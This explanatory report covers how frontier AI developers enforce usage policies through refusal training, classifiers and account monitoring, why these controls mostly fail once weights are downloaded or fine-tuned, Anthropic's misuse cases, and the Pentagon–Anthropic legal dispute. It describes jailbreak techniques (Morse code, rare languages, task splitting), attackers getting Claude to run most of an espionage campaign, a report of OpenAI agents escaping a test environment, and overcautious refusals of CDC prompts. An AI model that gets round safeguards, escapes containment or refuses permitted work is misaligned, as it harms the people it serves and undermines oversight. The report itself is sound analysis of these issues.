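# Usage policies and safeguards at frontier AI developers, and what is left of them once model weights are shared

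## How holding the weights lets a developer enforce rules

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI compete with them. A developer normally publishes a usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may do with its models and bans uses such as weapons development, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. To enforce these rules, developers train their models to decline certain requests, run software that screens conversations, check the identity of some customers and close the accounts of others. Nearly all of these safeguards work only while the developer itself runs the model, not when other people run their own copies.

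### Weights and access to them

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's answers. A program then uses the weights to compute an answer to each user's request. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file that contains the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model and change it.

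A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers run by its developer or by a cloud firm working for it. Users send requests over the internet and receive only the model's answers. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. People often call these models open source, although that term properly also covers the training code and data, which most developers keep private. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from no outside access to full publication without restrictions on use. The most important level for enforcing rules is the first at which a copy of the weights reaches a machine outside the developer's control.

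Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital could fine-tune a model to write better medical notes, and somebody else could fine-tune the same model to stop refusing requests. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, it requires either a copy of them or a service in which the developer makes the changes for the customer. Distillation is training a new model on the answers of an existing one, so that the new model gains some of its abilities. It requires neither the weights nor a fine-tuning service.

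### From a written rule to a working one

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company puts its usage policy into effect. A rule such as a ban on malicious software starts as written text. Anthropic's staff draft the policy with outside specialists in areas such as terrorism and child safety, who test the model with difficult requests to find weak points. The text gives the company grounds for acting against a customer and gives its engineers a goal to build towards, but it is not in the weights or on the servers.

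Refusal training puts part of the rule into the weights. The developer trains the model on examples and feedback that favour refusal, so that it declines a plain request for malware. Bengio and colleagues describe "jailbreaks" that get round this training, such as writing a request in Morse code, translating it into a language that is rare in the training data, or splitting the task into innocent-looking questions asked in separate conversations. One public effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Newer models resist many of the known tricks, but attackers keep finding others.

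Developers therefore put further checks around the model, such as classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and block or flag some of them. Anthropic runs several at once on its servers, each for a different kind of harm. When one detects a likely attempt to produce malware, the company's software can add instructions to the system prompt, the developer's text that precedes the user's. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the answer altogether. The classifiers use computing power, since they must process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). They can also mistakenly flag or block people with legitimate business.

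Account monitoring, which also runs on the developer's servers, looks at behaviour over time to catch misuse that no single message reveals. Anthropic's systems summarise individual exchanges and then analyse the summaries for each account, which can expose an influence operation whose separate messages all look ordinary. When monitoring finds misuse, the developer can warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account. It can also disable a single tool. Before the launch of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, tests showed that it could help people spread spam, so Anthropic added an option to disable it for accounts with signs of misuse. These sanctions also depend on the developer's servers, because closing an account doesn't stop someone who runs the model on their own computer.

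The last step is correction, in which the developer uses findings from monitoring to retrain the model, change the system prompt and improve detection. Retraining changes the weights, but the new weights reach every user only because the developer can replace the model on its own servers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, divides safeguards in much the same way. Its *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) separates measures that shape a model's knowledge or behaviour from those that detect misuse and control access from outside the model. The access controls include verified access, in which the developer places fewer restrictions on users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

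### What a download removes

An example with invented figures shows why the location of a safeguard matters. Suppose that refusal training lets through 10% of harmful requests, a classifier 20% and account monitoring 50%. If the three layers work independently, then out of 10,000 harmful requests, 1,000 get past the refusals, 200 of these also get past the classifier, and 100 (1% of the total) get past the monitoring as well. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifier or the monitoring, so even with the refusal training intact, all 1,000 would get through.

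| | Hosted model | Downloaded, unchanged | Downloaded, refusals trained away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training lets through | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Classifier lets through | 20% | absent | absent |
| Account monitoring lets through | 50% | absent | absent |
| Harmful requests that succeed, out of 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The file contains no classifier or monitoring, so downloading it is enough to multiply the successes by ten. The refusals come with the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, calls safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. It reports that a small number of harmful training examples can undo that training. Even fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken it by accident.

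The 1% figure assumes that the layers fail independently, but real layers often fail together. For example, a user who splits a task into innocuous parts gives the model nothing to refuse and the classifier nothing to flag. In the worst case, every request that gets past the refusals also gets past the other layers, and 10% succeed instead of 1%. This is one reason the Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards in combination, which can reveal weaknesses even when each component works correctly by itself.

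People also try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success, again assuming independence. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. The 50% in the table therefore understates the value of monitoring, provided that the user cannot open another account. The developer cannot count attempts made on a private machine.

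The new operator of a downloaded model can install classifiers and keep logs. A company with customers and a reputation has reasons to do so, and a bank probably will. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA on the shift of responsibility to operators, under which safeguards run by the original provider "are no longer universally enforceable". The operator now decides whether to add safeguards, and a criminal group that wants malware has no reason to.

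### Structured access

The argument that a developer should keep a dangerous model on its own servers comes from the idea of structured access, which Shevlane (2022) defined in *Structured Access* as a controlled interaction between user and system. He gave OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example and compared structured access to printing DNA to order. Laboratories that do this can sell the service widely and still screen each order, which would be impossible if every customer owned an unrestricted printer.

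Shevlane divides the necessary controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use a system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering the system, or building another one, to escape the use controls. Each kind depends on the other. For example, careful refusal training is of little use if the recipient can retrain the model.

Shevlane prefers hosted models because software is both information and a tool. Before 2022, debate about responsible publication mostly concerned which information to withhold. Shevlane argued that selective withholding works badly for a technology with good and bad uses, because a recipient who knows enough for the good uses also knows enough for the bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output, published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users either got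 no text or found a substitute for the code online and had the whole system. With a hosted model, people can use the tool without possessing the information, and the developer can watch for abuse, block a user, change the rules or withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

Hosting a model does not fully protect its safeguards. Many developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an online service, and Tse and colleagues point out that this fine-tuning can also override the safeguards. The developer still sees the requests, though, and can close the service.

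### How developers lose control, and why publication is final

A developer can lose control in three ways. First, it can publish the weights for download. Second, the weights can be stolen or leaked, which has much the same effect, but without the developer's consent or any precautions a planned release would have included. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Third, somebody can collect a hosted model's answers and use them to train a copy through distillation. The original weights never leave the servers, and the developer can still correct or withdraw its own model, but not the copy. Shevlane proposed limiting the number of queries per user to defend against this kind of copying.

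Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because each download is a complete copy that works without further contact with the developer. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, from which people download most open models, can remove a file. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but it does not affect copies on private disks, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere. The developer also cannot repair a fault in copies already downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but users must choose to adopt it, and those who benefit from the fault will keep the old one.

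Tse and colleagues note that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take back weights it has published. The decision to publish also has to account for new fine-tuning methods or better software around the model, which may make it more dangerous than it was on the day of release. This is the main argument for staged release, in which a developer opens access step by step and tests between the steps. Permanence also has a benefit, because a hospital or laboratory that has built its work on a downloaded model can go on using it if the developer raises its prices, changes its policy or goes out of business.

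### What open weights are good for

Tse and colleagues describe the benefits of sharing weights at length. Z.AI publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in the matter, but Bengio and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations, list many of the same benefits. Some research on how models work requires direct access to the weights, and outsiders who hold them can check a developer's claims. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, or work where the internet connection is poor. Communities can adapt a model to a language or profession that large companies neglect.

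Competition is another benefit. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the European digital bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. This is one company's figure for its own costs, but it shows why customers want an alternative to a few suppliers.

Open weights can help defenders too, because a control that keeps a powerful tool from attackers can also keep it from their victims. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, used the incident to argue that open weights help defenders. According to Cybernews's report of his account, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it lacked access to sufficiently capable frontier models.

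Guillaume Princen of Anthropic, which sells hosted models, has said that open weights carry "more risk by definition". According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA hold that openness alone does not determine a system's risk, which also depends on how the system is used and the safeguards around it. The two claims are compatible. Publishing a model's weights removes controls, but how much harm follows depends on what the model can do and on what people could already do without it. The risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible is usually called marginal risk. For a weak model, it may be close to nothing. Bengio and colleagues warn, however, that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each looked acceptable at the time.

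Another objection to hosted models, largely separate from misuse, is that the developer, by holding the weights, decides who may use a powerful technology and for what, and has a commercial interest in the decision. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He also argued that publishing a model does not distribute the power people worry about, because each user becomes free to use the model as they like but gains no say in how anyone else uses it. His reply shows that open weights are no substitute for public control, but that control would still have to be established. Shevlane accepts that without a wider framework of governance, the developer holds the power in practice.

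## Anthropic's usage policy and how it is enforced

Users are bound by Anthropic's usage policy because they accept it when they start using the company's services. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the policy part of the company's contract with anyone who uses the Claude app. A new version of the policy takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also covers businesses that build Claude into their own products, customers who buy access through a cloud firm, and people who use those products without dealing with Anthropic.

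### What the policy allows and forbids

The policy has three categories of rules. The Universal Usage Standards are bans that apply to everyone. The High-risk Use Case Requirements allow certain uses on conditions. For example, a lender may use Claude to assess loan applications, but a qualified person must review each recommendation and be able to change it, and the applicant must be told that AI was involved. Similar conditions apply in ten other areas, including medicine, law, hiring and housing. Some decisions in a person's favour need no review. Where the law permits, an insurer can let Claude approve a claim, but a person must check a refusal. If Claude controls machinery that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time. The machinery must also stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic.

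The Additional Use Case Guidelines cover particular kinds of product. Chatbots that serve the public must tell people they are talking to AI. Companies that deploy agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, are responsible for what the agents do.

The universal bans include one on weapons, which covers conventional, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear arms, as well as targeting software and the arming of drones. In biology, it covers work to change how lethal or transmissible an agent is, or how well it resists medical treatment. The cyber rules forbid users to search for weaknesses in a computer system, break into it or intercept its traffic without the owner's permission. They also forbid malware, but exempt security research that the owner has authorised.

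The surveillance rules forbid tracking people without their consent and building tools for that purpose. Nobody may use Claude to recommend whom the police should investigate, arrest or charge, or to pick out material for a government to censor. The rules still allow journalism, content moderation, and fraud checks that the account holder has agreed to. Separate rules protect Anthropic's platform. Users may not open several accounts to avoid detection, return after a ban, resell access without permission, use Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, or train other models on its answers without authorisation.

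The new version also bans sustained and needless cruelty towards Anthropic's models. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, Anthropic enforces this rule mainly by letting Claude end the conversation.

Whether a request breaks these rules often depends on facts that are not in the request. Scanning a company's network violates the policy unless the company ordered the scan, but the request may be identical in either case. Anthropic offers verified access for some security work of this kind. It may also agree to different restrictions with some government customers.

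Anthropic needs only to suspect a violation to warn the user, throttle the account (slow down its requests), limit what the account can do, or suspend or terminate the account. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, records that the previous wording listed only throttling, suspension and termination. The milder steps matter because many suspicions turn out to be wrong.

### Where OpenAI's rules differ

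OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, are much shorter than Anthropic's. The two companies' policies overlap on the gravest harms, such as weapons development, malicious hacking and the sexual exploitation of children, but differ elsewhere.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Allowed unless deceptive or disruptive | Banned, along with lobbying |
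| Police work | No decisions on whom to investigate, arrest or charge | Only after OpenAI's review and approval |
| Sexually explicit content about adults | Banned | No general ban; sexual violence and non-consensual content banned |
| Real-money gambling | No specific ban | Banned |
| Decisions about loans, jobs or housing | Human review, and disclosure that AI was involved | Human review |

The row on campaigning shows how much such rules can change. Anthropic used to ban all lobbying and campaign content. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban after users complained that it got in the way of policy research and civic education. Business Today reports that the 2026 version also drops the blanket ban on personalised voter targeting, which allows campaigns to prepare voter information in several languages. The policy still forbids deceptive targeting.

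OpenAI has changed both what its rules cover and how it enforces them. According to its list of past revisions, developers who built an application on its models needed the company's approval until October 2022. In November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. The 2026 policy again requires prior approval for users in national security, law enforcement or intelligence, and for firms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. In both cases, the company can learn little from monitoring alone about who the final user is or what the answers are for.

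### From a blocked request to a ban

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes a case that passed through every stage of enforcement. In May 2026 a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. They wanted to study how the virus spreads and escapes the immune system. Such work can help develop vaccines, but it can also make the virus more dangerous.

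At this stage the user's request had been blocked, but their account was still open. Under Anthropic's policy, a block does not by itself mean that anyone has broken the rules. The company's staff then reviewed the flagged exchange. They were worried that the application described civilian researchers but the work was to take place at a military research institute. They opened a full investigation, even though the classifier appeared to have blocked every exchange connected with the application.

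The investigators also examined the accounts linked to the request and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not sell it. Anthropic banned all the accounts it could associate with the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks behind it. It then shared its findings with other AI developers and government authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days.

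Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes this sequence, followed by improvements to classifiers and policies, as the team's normal way of working. The company shares information with governments "when relevant", which leaves the decision to its judgement. In its usage policy, it firmly commits to reporting in only one case, that of child sexual abuse material and related conduct. OpenAI also commits to reporting such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

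### Why a single flag proves little

Anthropic could not investigate every blocked request in this way. When violations are rare, nearly all flags are false, even if the classifier is very accurate. Suppose that one request in a million is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of 100 million requests, 100 are malicious, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,900, which makes about 100,000 false alarms, or roughly 1,000 for each true one. The probability that a flagged request is malicious is

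(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%.

Reviewing the 100,000 alarms at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours. Catching all the malicious requests instead of 99% of them would barely change the ratio of false alarms to true ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help more, but would still leave about 100 false alarms for each true one.

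A blocked answer usually does little harm to an innocent user, so a developer can tolerate many mistaken blocks. But banning everyone who triggers one would be indefensible. This is a good reason for Anthropic to distinguish blocks from violations.

Counting flags by account makes them far more informative. Suppose the 100 million requests come from 100,000 accounts with 1,000 requests each, and a single account sent all 100 malicious ones. An innocent account receives one false flag on average, while the malicious account receives about 100. If reviewers look only at accounts with ten or more flags, they will almost certainly find the malicious one. The chance that any innocent account reaches that threshold is about 1%.

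The calculation assumes that false flags fall at random, but in practice they cluster. A virologist who works on vaccines may trigger a biology classifier every day and would soon pass the threshold. Reviewers then need to know who the person is and where they work. Counting flags also fails if the 100 malicious requests come from 100 different accounts. Each of those accounts would have about two flags, but so would about a quarter of innocent accounts, or they would have more, so the malicious ones would not stand out. Investigators therefore also look for links between accounts.

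Information from outside the conversation changes the odds that a request is malicious. Among accounts connected to a group that Anthropic has already banned, perhaps one request in a hundred is malicious. The same classifier's flags on those accounts would be right about 91% of the time.

Some misuse can't be seen in any single message. Anthropic describes a buyer in Russia who used Claude to obtain goods for military customers in breach of European trade controls. The individual requests, for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, looked like ordinary office work. In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Each exchange looked like ordinary role play, but the studio was defrauding customers by telling them they were paying to talk to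 humans.

### What the developer can see

Judging an account over time requires a record of its conversations. Some business customers, such as those that handle medical or financial data, prefer zero data retention, which means the provider does not store requests and answers after processing them. A classifier can still screen each request as it passes through, but an investigator who becomes suspicious a month later has no conversations to review. Part of the chikungunya platform's traffic went through such a service, and after the bans its users continued to reach Claude through partners with the same arrangement. Anthropic concluded that a developer cannot offer advanced biological abilities safely without keeping at least some data. Keeping it would reduce honest customers' privacy, because stored conversations can leak.

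Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Anthropic's usage policy still applies to these customers, but the cloud firm holds their accounts and billing details. Anthropic may therefore need that firm's help to identify a user or to keep a banned customer from returning.

Unauthorised resale also makes it harder to attribute flags to individual users. One account in the September report served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A count of flags for that account would have combined the flags for all of them. The identity checks described in Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* do not solve this problem, because they apply to consumers and not to business customers or those who connect their own software to Claude.

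### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Anthropic gives code names beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", to people and organisations it has caught abusing AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and later identified it as an espionage operation. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a law firm's summary, lists about 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got past Claude's refusals, and Anthropic estimates that Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, from initially surveying a target's systems to preparing stolen data for removal.

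The safeguards stopped the campaign after it had begun to succeed. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that the attackers breached a small number of organisations. Anthropic published its account on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity. When software carries out most of an attack, even a few days between the first attack and the ban can be enough time to breach a target.

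Outsiders could verify little of this. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", but the evidence for that attribution and for Claude's share of the work was mainly in conversation records that only Anthropic held. The law firm and the press took their facts from Anthropic's report, so their accounts do not independently confirm it.

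The September 2026 report gives outsiders somewhat more to check. Anthropic published names and other technical traces of malware used by a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft had already described the group's method of theft in July. Victims can compare the traces with their own records, and a match would confirm the attack but not what Claude contributed to it.

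The methods of GTG-1002 also spread. By September 2026, Anthropic had found criminals, lone activists and state services using them, helped by publicly available software that directs AI models through the steps of an attack. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber violations between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer distinguishes the most dangerous users, and that the ability to organise AI systems into a larger operation matters more. This makes detection harder, because an amateur with good software can now resemble a professional.

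### Accounts banned over biological research

The September report describes four biology cases besides the chikungunya one. In one, which Anthropic discovered in May 2026, a researcher outside the United States used Claude over several weeks, in thousands of messages, to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because Anthropic's stronger models had classifiers that block such work, the researcher had used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical. On this evidence, the classifiers reduced the harm Claude could do but did not stop the project or lead to its quick discovery.

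In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5, a far more capable model, to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block the work, which was meant to identify a gene whose removal weakens the virus. The policy forbids users to "adjust" the virulence of a biological agent, which, read literally, covers weakening a virus as well as strengthening it. The written rule is therefore broader than the classifier that enforces it, but a classifier as broad as the rule would obstruct a good deal of vaccine research.

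The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or poisons. The classifiers let most of this work through by design, since Anthropic built them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 because the researchers were using Claude from unsupported regions, which is much easier to establish than what a user intends to do with a toxin.

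Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot both permit the good uses and prevent the bad ones. It therefore favours restricting the most advanced biological abilities to users it has checked. The cases support this view, but they do not show how much danger there was. Anthropic said it did not claim that the scientists meant any harm. To protect them from the consequences of exposure, it withheld the names of the institutions and countries, along with some of the agents and techniques, so no outside biologist can judge whether the company read the research correctly.

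Press reports made the findings sound firmer than they were. The Associated Press story *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) described blocked efforts by "bad actors", although the classifiers had let most or all of the work through in three of the five biology cases. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* presented a remark about laboratory tests of AI models as if Anthropic had made it about the cases themselves. Ortutay also noted that Anthropic's report came out while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety. Anthropic had reasons to look vigilant, but the report was not simply advertising, since the company admitted in it to having helped with questionable research.

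According to the report, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Customers can also change a model without receiving its weights. In hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that version. The developer can screen the examples before training and, before giving the customer access, test whether the new version still refuses harmful requests. After that, it can run its usual classifiers and account monitoring on the traffic, and delete the version if something goes wrong.

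Screening the examples is the weakest of these checks because even harmless examples can weaken refusals. A developer may find nothing wrong with the data and still end up with a less safe model. Testing the finished version can catch this, but only for the kinds of request the test includes. The developer has to automate the work because many customers may each create several versions.

Fine-tuning a hosted model can remove its refusals, but it does not weaken the classifiers around the model. In the earlier example of layered safeguards, which used invented figures, 100 of 10,000 harmful requests succeeded. If the hosted model lost all its refusals, 1,000 would succeed, compared with all 10,000 on a downloaded model in the same state. The developer therefore keeps its other layers of protection after hosted fine-tuning, provided that it applies them to customised versions as strictly as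 to the standard model.

### What enforcement misses

Developers publish the misuse they find, but outsiders do not know how much they miss. A total such as 832 banned accounts could reflect good detection or widespread abuse. To tell which, an independent auditor would need access to a random sample of conversations, including those no safeguard had flagged. Anthropic's published cases cannot serve as that sample, because Anthropic describes them as the most notable and novel it has found.

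Bans also come late, and they do not undo the help a user has already received. Criminals associated with the ShinyHunters group used one stolen access key for about three weeks to attack more organisations through Claude, while their activity appeared to come from the key's owner. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic blocked many but not all of their requests, and they test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic closed their accounts. By then they had built simulation tools that run offline without Claude.

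Users whom one provider turns away can go to another. The operators of the chikungunya platform began sending biology questions to other companies' models that answered them more readily. Anthropic shares its findings with competitors so they can act against the same people, but each company sets its own rules and decides how strictly to enforce them. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to develop software for attacking air defences was also running another model on an internal network. If that researcher moves the rest of the project to the internal model, no provider will receive the requests or have an account to close.

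## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

The United States military also runs AI models on closed networks, where the developer receives none of the requests. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, models that Anthropic made for national security work and supplied through partner companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Less than eight months later, it declared Anthropic a risk to national security because of two restrictions in the company's usage policy. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account and sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

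### From the contract to the designation

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), ordered his staff to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

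Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address some of what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

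Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

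The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close".

### What Anthropic can see on a classified network

Hardly any of the enforcement described in the previous section works on Claude Gov. Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and has no access to it afterwards, so it cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A limited monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. To change how the model behaves, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone installs it.

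The two restrictions therefore depend only on contract and training. Anthropic would learn of a breach only if the customer, a partner or a journalist revealed it. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic has no record of prompts to check such a report against.

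Refusal training still works without Anthropic's involvement, but it is poorly suited to enforcing either restriction. A request to match names across several databases can look the same whether the people are foreign agents or American citizens. Training can also block work that nobody meant to forbid. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

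In practice, Claude Gov is closer to a downloaded model than to a hosted one. Its main difference from a downloaded model is that Anthropic knows who has it and supplies it under agreed terms.

### The legal tools on each side

Anthropic could set conditions in its contracts and stop supplying new models if the Pentagon rejected or broke them. Withdrawing service takes effect slowly because the installed copy keeps working.

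Like any customer, the government can buy from somebody else, and Judge Lin noted that nobody disputed this. It can also apply pressure through a supply chain designation, which bars the company from work that other firms do for the Pentagon. Hegseth used two laws to make the designation. Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from 2010, when Congress feared that enemies would tamper with military computer systems through a global supply chain. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly.

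The Defense Production Act would have done the opposite by forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, but Hegseth never used it. An order under the act might have overridden the contract terms at once, but any refusals trained into the weights would have remained until someone retrained the model. Judge Lin also found the threat to use the act hard to reconcile with the designation, since Hegseth had treated Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger.

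### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Each law sends challenges to a different court, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March 2026.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Request to suspend the designation | Granted, 26 March | Refused, 8 April |
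| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Status in November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force |

Both courts had to consider the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. In a four-page memo written three days after Hegseth's announcement, Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic had any way to do this and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), dropped the claim. In San Francisco it also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque.

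Judge Lin found that the only remaining reason for the measures was the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic, which she traced to the company's public criticism. Hegseth and Trump had attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology when they announced the measures, and no one in the government had raised a supply chain concern before the dispute reached the press. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a chance to respond. She also held that Section 3252 did not give Hegseth the power to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

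The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about motive from the same record. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its advocacy. The majority also held that Section 4713 requires no hostile intent, so a supplier can be a risk because the way it trains a model might limit what the military can do, even if the supplier has no access to the model after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges accepted the Pentagon's fear that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

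The evidence that Claude would do so was weak. According to Steptoe, the majority relied on a model's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on a claim by Anthropic that a potential operation would violate its terms. The district court's order describes the CDC's trouble with the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and an unnamed executive's question about the use of Claude in an operation, after which Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The worry is still reasonable, because no tests can cover every situation in a war. But it applies to every developer's models, so Anthropic differed mainly in having put its limits in writing and defended them in public.

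Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read Section 4713 as requiring malicious intent too, and at the May hearing she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

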